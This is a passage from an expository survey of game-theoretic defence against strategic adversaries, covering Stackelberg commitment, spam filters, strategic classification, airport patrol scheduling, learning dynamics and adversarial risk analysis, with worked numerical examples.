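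That remedy fails when two attacks are worth the same to the attacker whatever the defender does. An optimistic calculation may then badly understate the defender's loss. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, prefer the pessimistic rule for spam because they see no reason to expect a spammer to cooperate.

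A bigger worry is that she may be wrong about his payoffs. Suppose she chooses p = 0.26, but a successful A earns him 1.2 instead of 1. Sending A is then worth 0.89 to him and sending B 0.78, so he sends A, and she loses 2.96 instead of 0.52. The same thing can happen if he misjudges p. She can guard against these errors by raising p, which adds fairly little to her loss. At p = 0.4 she loses 0.8, and he keeps sending B unless a successful A earns him at least 2, twice what she had thought. Raising p to 2/3 restores the minimax guarantee.

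### Spam filters that anticipate the spammer

Brückner and Scheffer built spam filters on the pessimistic version of the problem. The learner chooses the weights of a filter that scores each message and blocks those with positive scores. The senders see the filter and then alter their messages to lower the scores, but they incur a penalty that grows the further a message moves from its original form.

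Bilevel problems are hard to solve. Even the simplest kind, in which everything is linear, is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs manageable by assuming that the senders' losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and that a message can move freely in any direction. Each message then has exactly one best alteration, so ties no longer matter. If w is the filter's list of weights and φ(x) the list of numbers that describes message x, the altered message is

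φ(x) + τw, with τ negative.

The sender moves the message in the direction that lowers its score fastest, and τ sets how far. Substituting this response into the learner's problem leaves a single optimisation problem that standard software can solve, at least locally. In one simple version, the resulting filter is an existing type of classifier that uses a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail, which makes sense because only the spam will change.

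They tested the filters on four collections of email, three of them covering several years. For each test they trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, then measured accuracy on later mail in order of arrival. They compared every pair of methods at each point in time and counted the statistically significant differences. Their best filter, designed for senders who simply want low scores, did better than an ordinary support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. Compared with a filter designed for senders who want to maximise the learner's loss, it did better in 48 and worse in 9.

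Against a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, the Stackelberg filter won only 16 comparisons and lost 14. The Nash filter beat the worst-case filter 57 to 2. The improvement seems to have come from modelling the senders' aims realistically, and the order of play seems to have mattered little.

The advantage depended on how much the mail changed. On one collection, which covered only about three months, most of the methods did about equally well. The advantage also shrank as the filters got more training data. All of this mail was historical, so no spammer was responding to these particular filters. The results suggest that spam had drifted roughly as the model predicts, but they don't test whether a spammer will best-respond to the filter he faces.

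Benfield and colleagues dropped the assumption that the spammer has a single best response. Their adversary writes new messages by choosing how often each of 1,000 common words appears, and several choices may serve him equally well. They trained on the 2,000 oldest of 68,338 emails, and did the same with about 3.2 million Amazon reviews, some of them fake. On the emails, their filter was generally worse than an ordinary one until 2001 and better in later years. It also beat Brückner and Scheffer's method in every year from 2003, with at least one setting for the amount of simulated spam used in training. On the reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's method did better from 2004 to 2006, but the new one did better at every setting from 2012 to 2014.

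So the defender gives up some accuracy now for accuracy later. The amount of simulated spam matters a good deal. Adding 5 or 7.5 per cent of the real amount worked best, and 20 or 25 per cent was usually worst. Benfield and colleagues suggest that a simulated adversary with too much influence produces data that no longer resemble real data.

### Applicants who game the rules

Hardt and colleagues applied the commitment model to people who may be doing nothing dishonest. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. Once parents know that the office uses it, they can buy books that nobody will read.

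In their game, a Jury publishes a classifier, and a Contestant sees it and may change his features from x to y at a cost c(x, y) that both players know. The Jury wants her decision on the altered features to match what he deserved on his original ones. The Contestant gets +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he gains 2 by getting in and changes his features only if this costs less than 2. If the cost is exactly 2, he leaves them unchanged, which helps the Jury when he is unqualified and hurts her when he is qualified.

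The problem has a neat solution when costs are "separable", meaning that

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

The Contestant pays the difference between the price of his final position and the price of his starting position, or nothing if the difference is negative. Buying books is an example. If each book costs 0.04, a family will buy up to 49, for 1.96, to get a child admitted, but not 50. A school that wants to accept children from homes with more than 50 books should therefore require 100. Every family with 51 or more will meet the requirement, buying books if necessary, and no other family will, so the school accepts the same children as it would if nobody gamed the rule.

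This accuracy comes at the expense of families with between 51 and 99 books, who have to buy more books to get their children in, even though the school wanted those children anyway.

With separable costs, a threshold on c₂ is always enough, however complicated the group the Jury would ideally accept. If any accepted point is worth reaching for an applicant, the accepted point with the lowest c₂ is too, so only that point affects who gets in. The Jury therefore only has to choose the threshold, which she can estimate from labelled examples. Hardt and colleagues proved that with enough examples her result comes as close as she likes to the best possible against a Contestant who best-responds.

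For general costs, they proved that it is NP-hard to find even a close approximation to the best classifier, including when the Jury already knows the correct classification of every applicant. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) has since studied how hard it is to reach less ambitious goals, such as finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviews of places, half of them spam. They guessed the spammer's costs, assuming for example that he loses revenue by removing a web address or phone number but almost nothing by adding words. They then gave their algorithm a different cost function from the one that governed the simulated spammer. It still beat an ordinary support vector machine, even when the costs were substantially wrong and the spammer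 altered his posts only a little. This is good evidence that the Jury can do well despite mistakes about costs. But the simulated spammer always made his exact best response, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform against spammers who behave in some other way.

### Airport patrols

The best-known use of the commitment model is at Los Angeles International Airport. Since August 2007, a program called ARMOR has randomly chosen where the police set up road checkpoints and which terminals they patrol with dogs (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). The probabilities come from a Stackelberg game in which the police are unsure which type of attacker they face. Users can adjust or override the schedule (Pita and Jain, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*).

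According to the trade article *Police behaving predictably*, officials in February 2008 judged a six-month trial of the checkpoint schedules a success. Milind Tambe, one of the program's designers, told the magazine that attackers couldn't predict the schedule even if they had the software and all its inputs, and compared the task to matching the rolls of 50 dice. The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) counts such systems among the most successful real-world applications of game theory, though Tambe co-wrote it. Attacks on airports are too rare to show much about whether attackers respond as the model predicts.

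### When it doesn't matter whether the attacker is watching

The police may not know whether anyone is watching their patrols. If nobody is, the game is simultaneous, and its Nash equilibrium may require a different patrol from the optimal commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the optimal commitment often works in both cases. Their result covers security games in which the attacker hits only one target and any patrol able to cover a group of targets can instead cover any part of that group. In these games, every optimal commitment is also a strategy the defender plays in some Nash equilibrium. Any of the defender's equilibrium strategies also forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's, so the defender doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing.

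The proof starts with a commitment that leaves the attacker better off than it needs to. The defender could then increase the cover on all his favourite targets, by amounts that keep them his favourites. He would still attack one of them, and she would gain because it would be better guarded. An optimal commitment must therefore minimise his best attainable payoff. In these games, the strategies that do this are exactly her Nash strategies. The condition on patrols matters because she has to be able to adjust the cover on one target without changing the cover on the others.

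(Korzhyk and colleagues call this a minimax strategy, because it minimises the attacker's maximum payoff. It isn't the minimax strategy of the previous section, which limits the defender's own loss.)

The message game meets the condition, and p = 1/4 is indeed the defender's strategy in both versions. But her losses differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker sends A a third of the time, which makes her indifferent between screening A and screening B. Her average loss is

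1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 4/3,

compared with 1/2 when he observes her commitment and sends B. The theorem tells her that she can choose the same strategy in both cases. She would still much rather he were watching.

Los Angeles airport satisfies the condition because each patrol covers a single target. The US air marshals don't, because a marshal has to fly a complete tour and can't guard only the outward flight. Korzhyk and colleagues show what can go wrong in an example with four targets and one patrol, which must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

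| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender would much prefer an attack on target 1. If the attacker is watching, she covers the first pair half the time. He then expects a payoff of 3.5 from either target in that pair, and she gets 9.5 if he attacks target 1. Covering the pair any more often would make target 2 more attractive to him than target 1.

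The defender won't keep to this arrangement if the attacker isn't watching. He never wants to attack targets 3 or 4, so she has no reason to patrol them and always covers the first pair. He foresees this and attacks target 2, and she gets −2. This problem would not arise if the patrol could guard only target 2.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When there was a single attack but each patrol had to cover two or three targets at once, the optimal commitment was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and in none once there were enough different patrol routes.

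The two strategies often differed when attackers could hit several targets at once, even if each patrol covered only one. Suppose an attack on some target would be a disaster for the defender whether she guards it or not. Guards are worth posting there if the attackers are watching, because they drive the attack elsewhere. Otherwise the guards deter no one and would be more useful at another target. Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what a defender should do in such a game when she doesn't know whether the attackers can see her.

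### Learning what the attacker wants

In all these models, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs or has a reasonable estimate of them. If she doesn't, she may be able to learn from repeated attacks. The usual measure of success is regret, which is the difference between what she lost over T rounds and what she would have lost by using the best fixed commitment throughout, with the attackers responding to that commitment. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the average per round shrinks towards zero. A typical good result is regret proportional to √T, where a hundred times as many rounds bring ten times the total regret and the average falls to a tenth.

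*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who knows what each type of attacker wants but not how common each type is. In each round she commits to a mixed strategy, the attackers' types are drawn from a fixed distribution, and the attackers best-respond to her strategy. She can achieve regret of about √T over T rounds, even if she sees only the attackers' actions and not their types.

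Knowing every type's payoffs is a strong assumption, since a security agency, for example, would have to know which targets every possible attacker prefers. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, found that without this knowledge, seeing the attackers' actions is no longer enough to keep regret low. For any learning method, there is a game with only a few moves and types in which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for about 2²ᴸ rounds, where L is the number of bits needed to write down the attackers' payoffs.

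The proof uses a game in which the defender's good strategies all lie in one tiny region among exponentially many. Every strategy outside that region produces the same feedback, so the defender can do no better than search the regions one by one. With 32-bit payoffs, the search takes on the order of 2⁶⁴ rounds, which is more than half a million years at a million rounds a second. The search would eventually succeed, and most real games are presumably easier than this one, but no method can guarantee useful learning in every game.

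The result changes if the defender also learns the attacker's type after each round, as she might after an arrest. She needs only a label for the type, and can infer what that type wants from its behaviour. In each stage of Bollini and colleagues' method, she estimates how common the types are, learns how the common ones respond to different commitments, and discards the commitments that clearly perform too poorly. She then halves the error she will tolerate and begins the next stage. Regret grows at about √T, although the amount of learning required can grow exponentially with the number of moves she has.

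In both of these papers, attackers are drawn from a fixed distribution. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) removes that restriction. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits can all change from round to round, and an adversary may choose them based on everything that has happened so far. For example, someone who controls a network of hijacked computers can attack more servers as the network grows. The defender knows every type's payoffs, but after each round she may see only the combined outcome of all the attacks. Her regret over T rounds still grows no faster than √T. Chen and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate in their model. Earlier methods for related problems had slightly or considerably worse rates.

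| | Attackers' payoffs | Who turns up | What the defender sees | Regret over T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnat and colleagues | Known | Random draw, fixed odds | Actions | About √T |
| Bollini and colleagues | Unknown | Random draw, fixed odds | Actions | Can be proportional to T for about 2²ᴸ rounds |
| Bollini and colleagues | Unknown | Random draw, fixed odds | Actions and types | About √T |
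| Chen and colleagues | Known | An adversary's choice | Combined outcome | √T |

In every row, the attackers consider only the current round when they respond. Personnat and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and consider it reasonable for security games, where they expect followers to maximise their immediate gain. Even in Chen and colleagues' model, where an adversary chooses which attackers to send, each attacker makes its best response for that round. The assumption is fair for a crowd of people who each attack once, but less so for a spammer who faces the same filter every day, since he may be willing to lose some money this week so that the filter learns the wrong patterns.

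## Treating both sides as learners

A mail provider and a spammer keep adjusting to each other, and neither clearly moves first. The Stackelberg model assumes that the defender moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on how often each side updates.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, the spammer does best to write messages that pass that filter. If the email provider retrains it every couple of hours and the spammer rewrites his messages once a week, the filter he studied will be replaced soon after he finishes, so he should choose messages that will do well after the filter has reacted to them. This makes him the leader and the provider the follower, although their moves and payoffs have not changed.

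Some people already move first and let the learner respond. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the platform's pricing program to raise fares, and then logged back on. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) gives data poisoning as another case in which the learner follows, since the attacker plants misleading examples before the learner trains on them.

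Two providers with the same kind of filter and the same spammers can therefore be playing different games, just because one retrains more often. Anyone who models the defender as moving first assumes that the defender adapts more slowly than the attacker. This may well be wrong for a large online platform, which can often retrain much faster than its users can change their behaviour.

### One game at several speeds

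The zero-sum message game shows how much timing can matter. The defender loses 4 if a type A message gets through and 2 if a type B message does. Suppose neither side randomises and each plays its best response to the other's last move.

Suppose the attacker adjusts just before each attack. When the defender is screening A, he sends B and she loses 2. She switches to screening B, so he sends A and she loses 4. She then switches back to A and the cycle repeats, with an average loss of 3 per attack.

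If the defender adjusts first, she never loses anything. The attacker has chosen B because she was screening A, but she sees his choice and switches to B before the message arrives. When he turns to A, she again switches in time.

If both adjust at the same time, each responds to the other's previous move, and her losses run 0, 2, 0, 4.

| When the sides adjust | Defender's losses | Average |
|---|---|---|
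| Attacker adjusts just before each attack | 2, 4, 2, 4, … | 3 |
| Both adjust at the same moment | 0, 2, 0, 4, … | 1.5 |
| Defender adjusts just before each attack | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Defender screens A with probability 2/3, by a hidden draw | 0, 2 or 4 | 4/3 |

The last row shows the minimax strategy. A defender who reacts to a quicker attacker does much worse than this. She even does worse than a defender who never reacts and always screens A, who loses only 2 a round.

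An attacker who switches at an intermediate speed causes an intermediate loss. Suppose he changes type after every campaign of k messages, and the defender reacts after each message. The first message of each campaign gets through, and she blocks the other k − 1. She loses 2 in one campaign and 4 in the next, so her average loss per message is 3/k. Reacting therefore beats the minimax strategy when k is at least 3.

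A slow attacker can avoid this by playing his own minimax mixture, which gives the defender an average loss of 4/3 whatever she does. Once both sides randomise in secret, the order of play stops mattering, so in a zero-sum game speed is an advantage only against a predictable opponent.

In the general-sum version, where a successful A earns the attacker 1 and a successful B earns him 3, the order matters even if both sides randomise. When the defender leads, she loses about 1/2 a round and he gains about 3/4. If he leads instead, sending A just over a third of the time, her best response is to screen A. He then gains 3 from each B message, or about 2 a round, and she loses about 4/3 a round. Each side would therefore prefer to lead, which here means adapting more slowly than the other.

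### Epochs and the two equilibria

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates τ times. The attackers' pace is fixed, and the defender chooses hers. She is "proactive" if she updates more slowly than the attackers and "reactive" if she updates faster.

Write θ for the defender's model and μ for what the attackers do, such as the length and wording of their spam. L(μ, θ) is her loss and R(μ, θ) is theirs. Let μ_BR(θ) be the attackers' best response to θ, and θ_BR(μ) the defender's best response to μ. Each side's "Stackelberg risk" is what it loses as leader once the follower has finished adjusting:

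SR_L(θ) = L(μ_BR(θ), θ) if the defender leads

SR_R(μ) = R(μ, θ_BR(μ)) if the attackers lead

The defender-led equilibrium is the θ that minimises SR_L, and the attacker-led equilibrium is the μ that minimises SR_R.

The faster side has time to reach its best response between two updates by the slower side. The slower side therefore incurs its Stackelberg risk after each choice, and if it learns to reduce its losses, it ends up at the equilibrium in which it leads. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) had already described a slow learner as the leader and a fast one as the follower. Zrnic and colleagues added that the defender can choose whether to lead or follow.

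A proactive defender usually can't calculate how attackers will respond, so she has to experiment. In each epoch she nudges her model in a random direction, waits for the attackers to settle, and measures her loss. She then steps in the opposite direction to the nudge, by an amount proportional to the loss. She steps back further from nudges that raise her loss than from nudges that lower it, so over many epochs she drifts towards lower risk. Zrnic and colleagues proved that her total regret over T epochs grows no faster than about √d × T^(3/4), where d is the number of model parameters. This holds if SR_L is convex and the attackers learn well enough within long epochs. The rate is slow, since halving the bound on her average regret takes 16 times as many epochs.

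A reactive defender has an easier job because she only retrains on the current data until her model settles, while the attackers do the experimenting. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the attackers eventually do as well as they would have with the best fixed choice of μ, given how she would have reacted to it (a form of policy regret). Both sides' average losses then approach those of the attacker-led equilibrium.

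### When both sides prefer the attacker to lead

Zrnic and colleagues found standard learning problems in which both sides gain if the defender lets the adversary lead.

The simplest example is a linear regression with one feature x, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome equal to x plus noise. The defender predicts the outcome as θx. Each person wants a high prediction and can add up to B to their x.

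If the defender leads, people add the full B, because adding more always helps them when her model is fixed. She anticipates this and gives the feature a weight of only 1/(1 + B²), which is 1/5 when B = 2. People then raise their predictions by 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, and her loss is 0.4 above the minimum that the noise imposes.

If the attackers lead, they know she will retrain. Adding μ to the feature makes her cut its weight to 1/(1 + μ²), so they raise their predictions by μ/(1 + μ²). This gain is highest at μ = 1, so they stop there although they could go to 2. They gain 0.5, and her loss is 0.25 above the minimum. Both sides are better off because the prospect of retraining leads the attackers to add less, which lets her rely on the feature more. If B is 1 or less, they add all of it in either case, so the order makes no difference.

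This example leaves out the constant term that a regression normally has. With a constant term, the defender could subtract the shared shift, and nobody would gain from the shift.

The result for logistic regression, a common method of sorting cases into two classes, is more relevant to spam. Only people whose correct label is negative, such as spammers, change their features, so a constant term can't cancel the shift. They all make the same change, of size at most B. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, whatever the original data, neither side does worse when the attackers lead, and that in some cases both do strictly better.

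They illustrated this with simulations of 50,000 epochs each on 100 data points. The first set used one feature, and the faster side made 200 updates per epoch. With a cap on changes of B = 2, both sides did better under attacker leadership when 10 or 50 per cent of the cases were truly positive. When 90 per cent were positive, or when B was 1, the two equilibria coincided. The second set used two features, 100 updates per epoch, and a penalty on large changes instead of a cap. With a penalty weight of 1, both sides again did better when the attackers led. With a weight of 20, the gap shrank, and it vanished when 90 per cent of the cases were positive. In these simulations, which side led mattered most when manipulation was lightly restricted and many people could do it.

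For spammers who adapt once a week, 50,000 epochs would take more than 900 years, so the simulations show the long-run outcome rather than what a provider would see. A bigger problem is that the attackers all choose one μ together. A single spammer among thousands hardly affects how the filter retrains, so he has little reason to hold back for the others' benefit. The ride-hailing drivers had to coordinate. The result therefore fits one dominant attacker or an organised group better than many independent attackers.

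Faster retraining can also backfire. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) model lenders with low, medium or high standards and applicants who can improve their finances or fake them. Both groups gradually adopt whatever has been working. In this model, faster retraining can lead to a state where unqualified applicants mostly cheat. In another version, behaviour cycles as lenders relax, faking spreads, lenders become strict, applicants improve, and lenders relax again. These applicants don't anticipate retraining as Zrnic and colleagues' attackers do, which may be why faster retraining doesn't restrain them.

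### Attackers who think ahead

A proactive defender relies on attackers responding honestly to her current defence, but an attacker who expects to face her again may prefer to mislead her.

Suppose the defender in the general-sum message game doesn't know the attacker's payoffs and is searching for the lowest probability p of screening A at which he still sends B. The true answer is about 1/4. When she tries p = 1/2, B is worth 1.5 to him and A only 0.5, but he sends A anyway, giving up 1 in that round to deceive her. She concludes that she must screen A more than half the time. From then on he earns at least 1.5 a round instead of 0.75, and she loses at least 1 a round instead of 1/2.

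*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers of this kind. The attacker knows the defender's learning method and values a payoff t rounds ahead at γᵗ times its face value, where γ is between 0 and 1. He may discount later payoffs because he might not be around to receive them, and γ is then his chance of surviving to the next round. His horizon, roughly the number of rounds he cares about, is 1/(1 − γ).

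With γ = 0.9, his extra 0.75 a round is worth 0.75 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.75 to him if it starts in the next round, so he gains a lot by misleading her. If she waits D rounds before acting on anything he does, the extra is worth only 0.75 × 0.9ᴰ/0.1. This falls below 1 when D reaches 20, and he then loses more by misleading her than he gains.

The general argument is just as short. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything he can earn from D rounds ahead onwards is worth at most

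ε = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

He will therefore never give up more than ε today to influence her, and he behaves almost as if he were short-sighted. Bringing ε below 0.01 takes a delay of 66 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 917 rounds for γ = 0.99.

This approach has two drawbacks for the defender. The attacker's responses can still be slightly wrong, which matters when two attacks are worth nearly the same to him, so her learning method has to tolerate small errors. She also learns more slowly. The simplest way to impose the delay is to run D copies of a learning method in rotation, but this can multiply her regret by D.

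Haghtalab and colleagues often found methods with lower regret. In their method for security games, the defender experiments in one round, then uses the best defence found so far for a long stretch before experimenting again. When the attacker hits a target, the defender infers that the best defence covers it at least about as well as the current one does. She then raises her lower limit on that target's coverage to the current level, minus a margin for error. With n targets, her regret is about n × (log T + 1/(1 − γ)), ignoring smaller factors, so the attacker's patience adds the same amount to her losses however long the game lasts. In strategic classification, patience multiplies the regret bound by the fourth root of the attacker's horizon, so a horizon of 16 rounds doubles the bound.

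Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining the only effective remedy against spammers who probe for good words. Haghtalab and colleagues' defender, by contrast, can deliberately react slowly because she already knows all the possible attacks and is learning what the attacker wants. A mail provider who waited 917 rounds before reacting to a new trick would let it through all that time. The provider may need to respond quickly to new tricks and slowly to evidence about attackers' aims, although any quick reaction gives a patient attacker something to exploit.

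Delay may not always be necessary. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) uses an average-case analysis to show that a leader can gain from learning even when nothing limits how far ahead the follower plans.

### Attackers who respond to the average

*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies another kind of attacker, who doesn't look ahead but responds to the average of everything the defender has done so far. If the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, she can handle him easily by playing her Stackelberg strategy every round. The average of her play then approaches that strategy, and he responds to it.

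If she doesn't know his payoffs, her experiments take longer as the game goes on. Suppose she has screened A in half of 1,000 rounds and wants to see how he would respond to a quarter. Even if she stops screening A, it will take another 1,000 rounds to bring the average down to a quarter. After a million rounds, the same experiment would take another million. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that finding the Stackelberg strategy can take exponentially longer against attackers of this kind.

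Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore aim for an easier goal, a local Stackelberg equilibrium. This is a strategy that the defender can't improve much by small changes, although a very different strategy might be better. Formally, if the attacker best-responds, no change of size up to δ gains the defender more than εδ.

In this method, the defender shifts her average in small steps, in whatever direction helps her, as long as the attacker's response stays the same. When his response changes, she backtracks to find the boundary where it switched. Near that boundary, she checks whether any neighbouring response would suit her better, and if so moves across and continues from there. She stops when no nearby option offers a worthwhile gain.

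The number of rounds the defender needs grows only polynomially with the number of moves in the game, but exponentially as the error she allows, ε, shrinks. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this exponential growth. In their hardest games, the defender must lead the average along a winding path of about 1/ε small regions. She can move the average by only about 1/t in round t, so the total distance she can move it in t rounds grows like the logarithm of t. If one path takes 1,000 rounds, a path twice as long takes on the order of a million.

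A local equilibrium can be much worse than the best commitment. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that in security games the two are equally good for the defender, so she can search locally without getting a worse result.

### What a defender could measure

The theory works best when one side is much faster than the other. Zrnic and colleagues proved most of their results for the limit in which the faster side makes infinitely many updates per epoch. They also found that a fixed number is enough when attackers steadily improve on a well-behaved objective and start each epoch where they left off. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) requires four separate speeds for two players, because each player experiments at one rate and updates at another.

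Without such a gap, the leader may learn very little. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that average regret may not shrink when both sides explore at once. If the leader waits for the follower to finish exploring, total regret grows only as about T^(2/3). The attacker who averages the past reacts more slowly every round, so he has no fixed speed to compare with the leader's.

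The defender can at least partly measure how fast each side adapts. She knows her own retraining schedule, and she can estimate the attackers' pace from her logs by timing how soon the incoming mail changes after each change to the filter. Zrnic and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that large companies already monitor shifts in their data. But mail also changes for innocent reasons, and attackers work at different speeds.

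Attackers can also choose how fast they learn. Zrnic and colleagues point out that this creates a "meta-game" over who leads. If both sides want to lead, each may end up waiting for the other to move. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related case, in which two firms set the learning rates of their pricing programs. In some markets each firm always gains by learning faster, so no pair of speeds is an equilibrium unless something caps them. In others, a firm that cuts its prices quickly makes its rival do the same, and both may settle on moderate speeds. Whether an attacker prefers to learn quickly or slowly therefore depends on the payoffs, and the defender may not know the attacker's.

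The defender also can't observe an attacker's patience directly. For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by running several copies of their method with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which increases regret modestly.

The attacker's learning rule is the hardest thing to establish. Zrnic and colleagues assume only that attackers have vanishing regret, but *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that ordinary regret guarantees can mean little in this setting, because the possible changes differ from person to person and may be practically unlimited in number.

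The defender can estimate how attackers have responded to the defences she has tried. In *Adaptive learning in two-player Stackelberg games with application to network security* (Yang, Poovendran and Hespanha, 2021), she assumes that the attacker's response follows a formula with unknown coefficients. She updates her estimates of the coefficients whenever her predictions are wrong, while adjusting her defence to lower her predicted loss. If the formula is right, her predicted loss comes within any chosen margin of her actual loss in finite time. If it is only approximately right, the method guarantees this only for margins larger than the formula's error. Accurate predictions don't prove that the coefficients are correct, though, unless she has varied her defence enough. A defender who has kept much the same filter for years may predict her losses under it very well and still have little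 idea what they would be under a different one.

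## Modelling what a particular attacker believes

To calculate a Nash equilibrium, the defender and the attacker must each know what the other wants. In a Stackelberg model, the attacker only has to see the defence, but the defender, who moves first, still has to know the attacker's payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in 2009, assumes that neither side has this knowledge. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims, beliefs and way of reasoning, uses them to forecast his actions, and picks the defence that does best on average against that forecast.

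### The objection to common knowledge

A defender can study her own preferences, but she would need the attacker to disclose his. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) regard such disclosure as unrealistic in counterterrorism and cybersecurity. An equilibrium calculation uses a single number in place of the unknown preferences, and the result can depend heavily on that number. In the message game, a small mistake about how much the attacker gained from a successful A raised the defender's loss more than fivefold.

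Banks and colleagues add that behavioural economists have repeatedly found that people don't play as game theory prescribes. They also share the familiar worries that a game can have several equilibria and that guarding against the worst case can sacrifice a lot. They admit that none of these objections is decisive, but argue for forecasting the opponent because sensible people already do it. An employee who wants a raise, for example, first works out what the boss values, and she will probably be disappointed if she gets this wrong.

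### From beliefs to a forecast

Let u(d, a) be the defender's payoff when she chooses defence d and the attacker chooses attack a, and let π(a) be her probability that he chooses a. She picks the d that maximises

Σ u(d, a) π(a), summed over every attack a.

If chance also affects the outcome, she averages over that too, which is ordinary risk analysis. The hard part is finding π(a), and she gets it by solving the attacker's problem for him:

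1. She writes down the choice he faces. He wants the attack with the highest expected payoff, given his own payoffs and how likely he thinks each defence is.
2. She doesn't know his payoffs or his beliefs, so she gives each a probability distribution.
3. She draws one set of payoffs and beliefs at random, finds the best attack for an attacker who has them, and records it.
4. She repeats this many times. The share of draws in which a comes out best is her estimate of π(a).

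Suppose that in the general-sum message game the attacker can't see what the defender is screening. She is sure that a successful B earns him 3, but thinks a successful A is equally likely to earn him 1 or 3. She has no idea what probability r he gives to her screening A, so she treats all values of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If A earns him 1, he sends it when 1 − r is greater than 3r, which means when r is below 1/4. If A earns him 3, he sends it when r is below 1/2. Her forecast that he sends A is therefore

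1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8,

and about 375 of 1,000 simulated attackers would do so. She expects to lose 2 × 5/8 = 1.25 if she screens A and 4 × 3/8 = 1.5 if she screens B, so she screens A.

This is slightly better than the minimax loss of 4/3, but it is only an average over her own beliefs. If the attacker always sends B, she loses 2 a round. Under this method, she also screens A every time. For a fixed forecast, her expected loss is linear in the probability of screening A, so she can't gain by randomising. An attacker who reconstructed her forecast would therefore know what she was going to do.

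### Doing without a common prior

The Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi proposed in 1967, also puts probabilities on types of attacker. But it assumes that both players start from the same probabilities, called the common prior, and that each knows the other does. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this no more realistic in security than common knowledge of the payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis uses only the defender's probabilities, which the attacker needn't share or know about.

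When the attacker sees the defence before moving, the two methods lead to the same recommendation. Banks and colleagues show that the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs can be rewritten as a prior over attacker types. Here the risk analyst contributes a procedure for arriving at that prior.

When the two sides move simultaneously, a Bayesian game and adversarial risk analysis can give different answers, because an equilibrium requires the attacker to be right about the defender's strategy. The Bayesian game in the example above has one equilibrium, in which the defender screens A exactly half the time, the attacker knows this, and she loses 4/3 on average. Adversarial risk analysis lets her assume that he is wrong about her strategy and try to profit from his mistake.

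### What he thinks she thinks

The weakest input in the example was r, the attacker's belief about the defender. The defender could try to derive r by asking how the attacker would analyse her problem, but then she needs to know what he thinks she expects him to do. Game theorists organise this regress into levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about his opponent, a level-1 player does his best against a level-0 opponent, and so on.

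In the message game, which message the defender should screen depends on the level at which she stops reasoning. A level-0 attacker sends A or B with equal probability, so a level-1 defender screens A. A level-2 attacker foresees this and sends B, so a level-3 defender screens B. A level-4 attacker then sends A, so a level-5 defender screens A again. The recommendation keeps alternating however many levels are added.

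Banks and colleagues advise stopping when the defender has no more information to use, and giving whatever is still unknown a "non-informative" distribution, such as the even spread over r. The choice of distribution can still change the advice. The even spread produced a forecast of 3/8, which is above the 1/3 at which the advice changes. If the defender had thought values of r below 1/2 only half as likely as values above it, her forecast would have dropped to 1/4 and she would have screened B.

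Banks and colleagues cite studies finding that people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess, which is a reason to stop at a low level. The finding may not hold for a criminal group that has months to plan. The defender can hedge by spreading her probabilities over several kinds of attacker, for example one-third on an equilibrium player, one-third on level 0 and one-third on level 1, but she must assess more quantities for each kind she adds.

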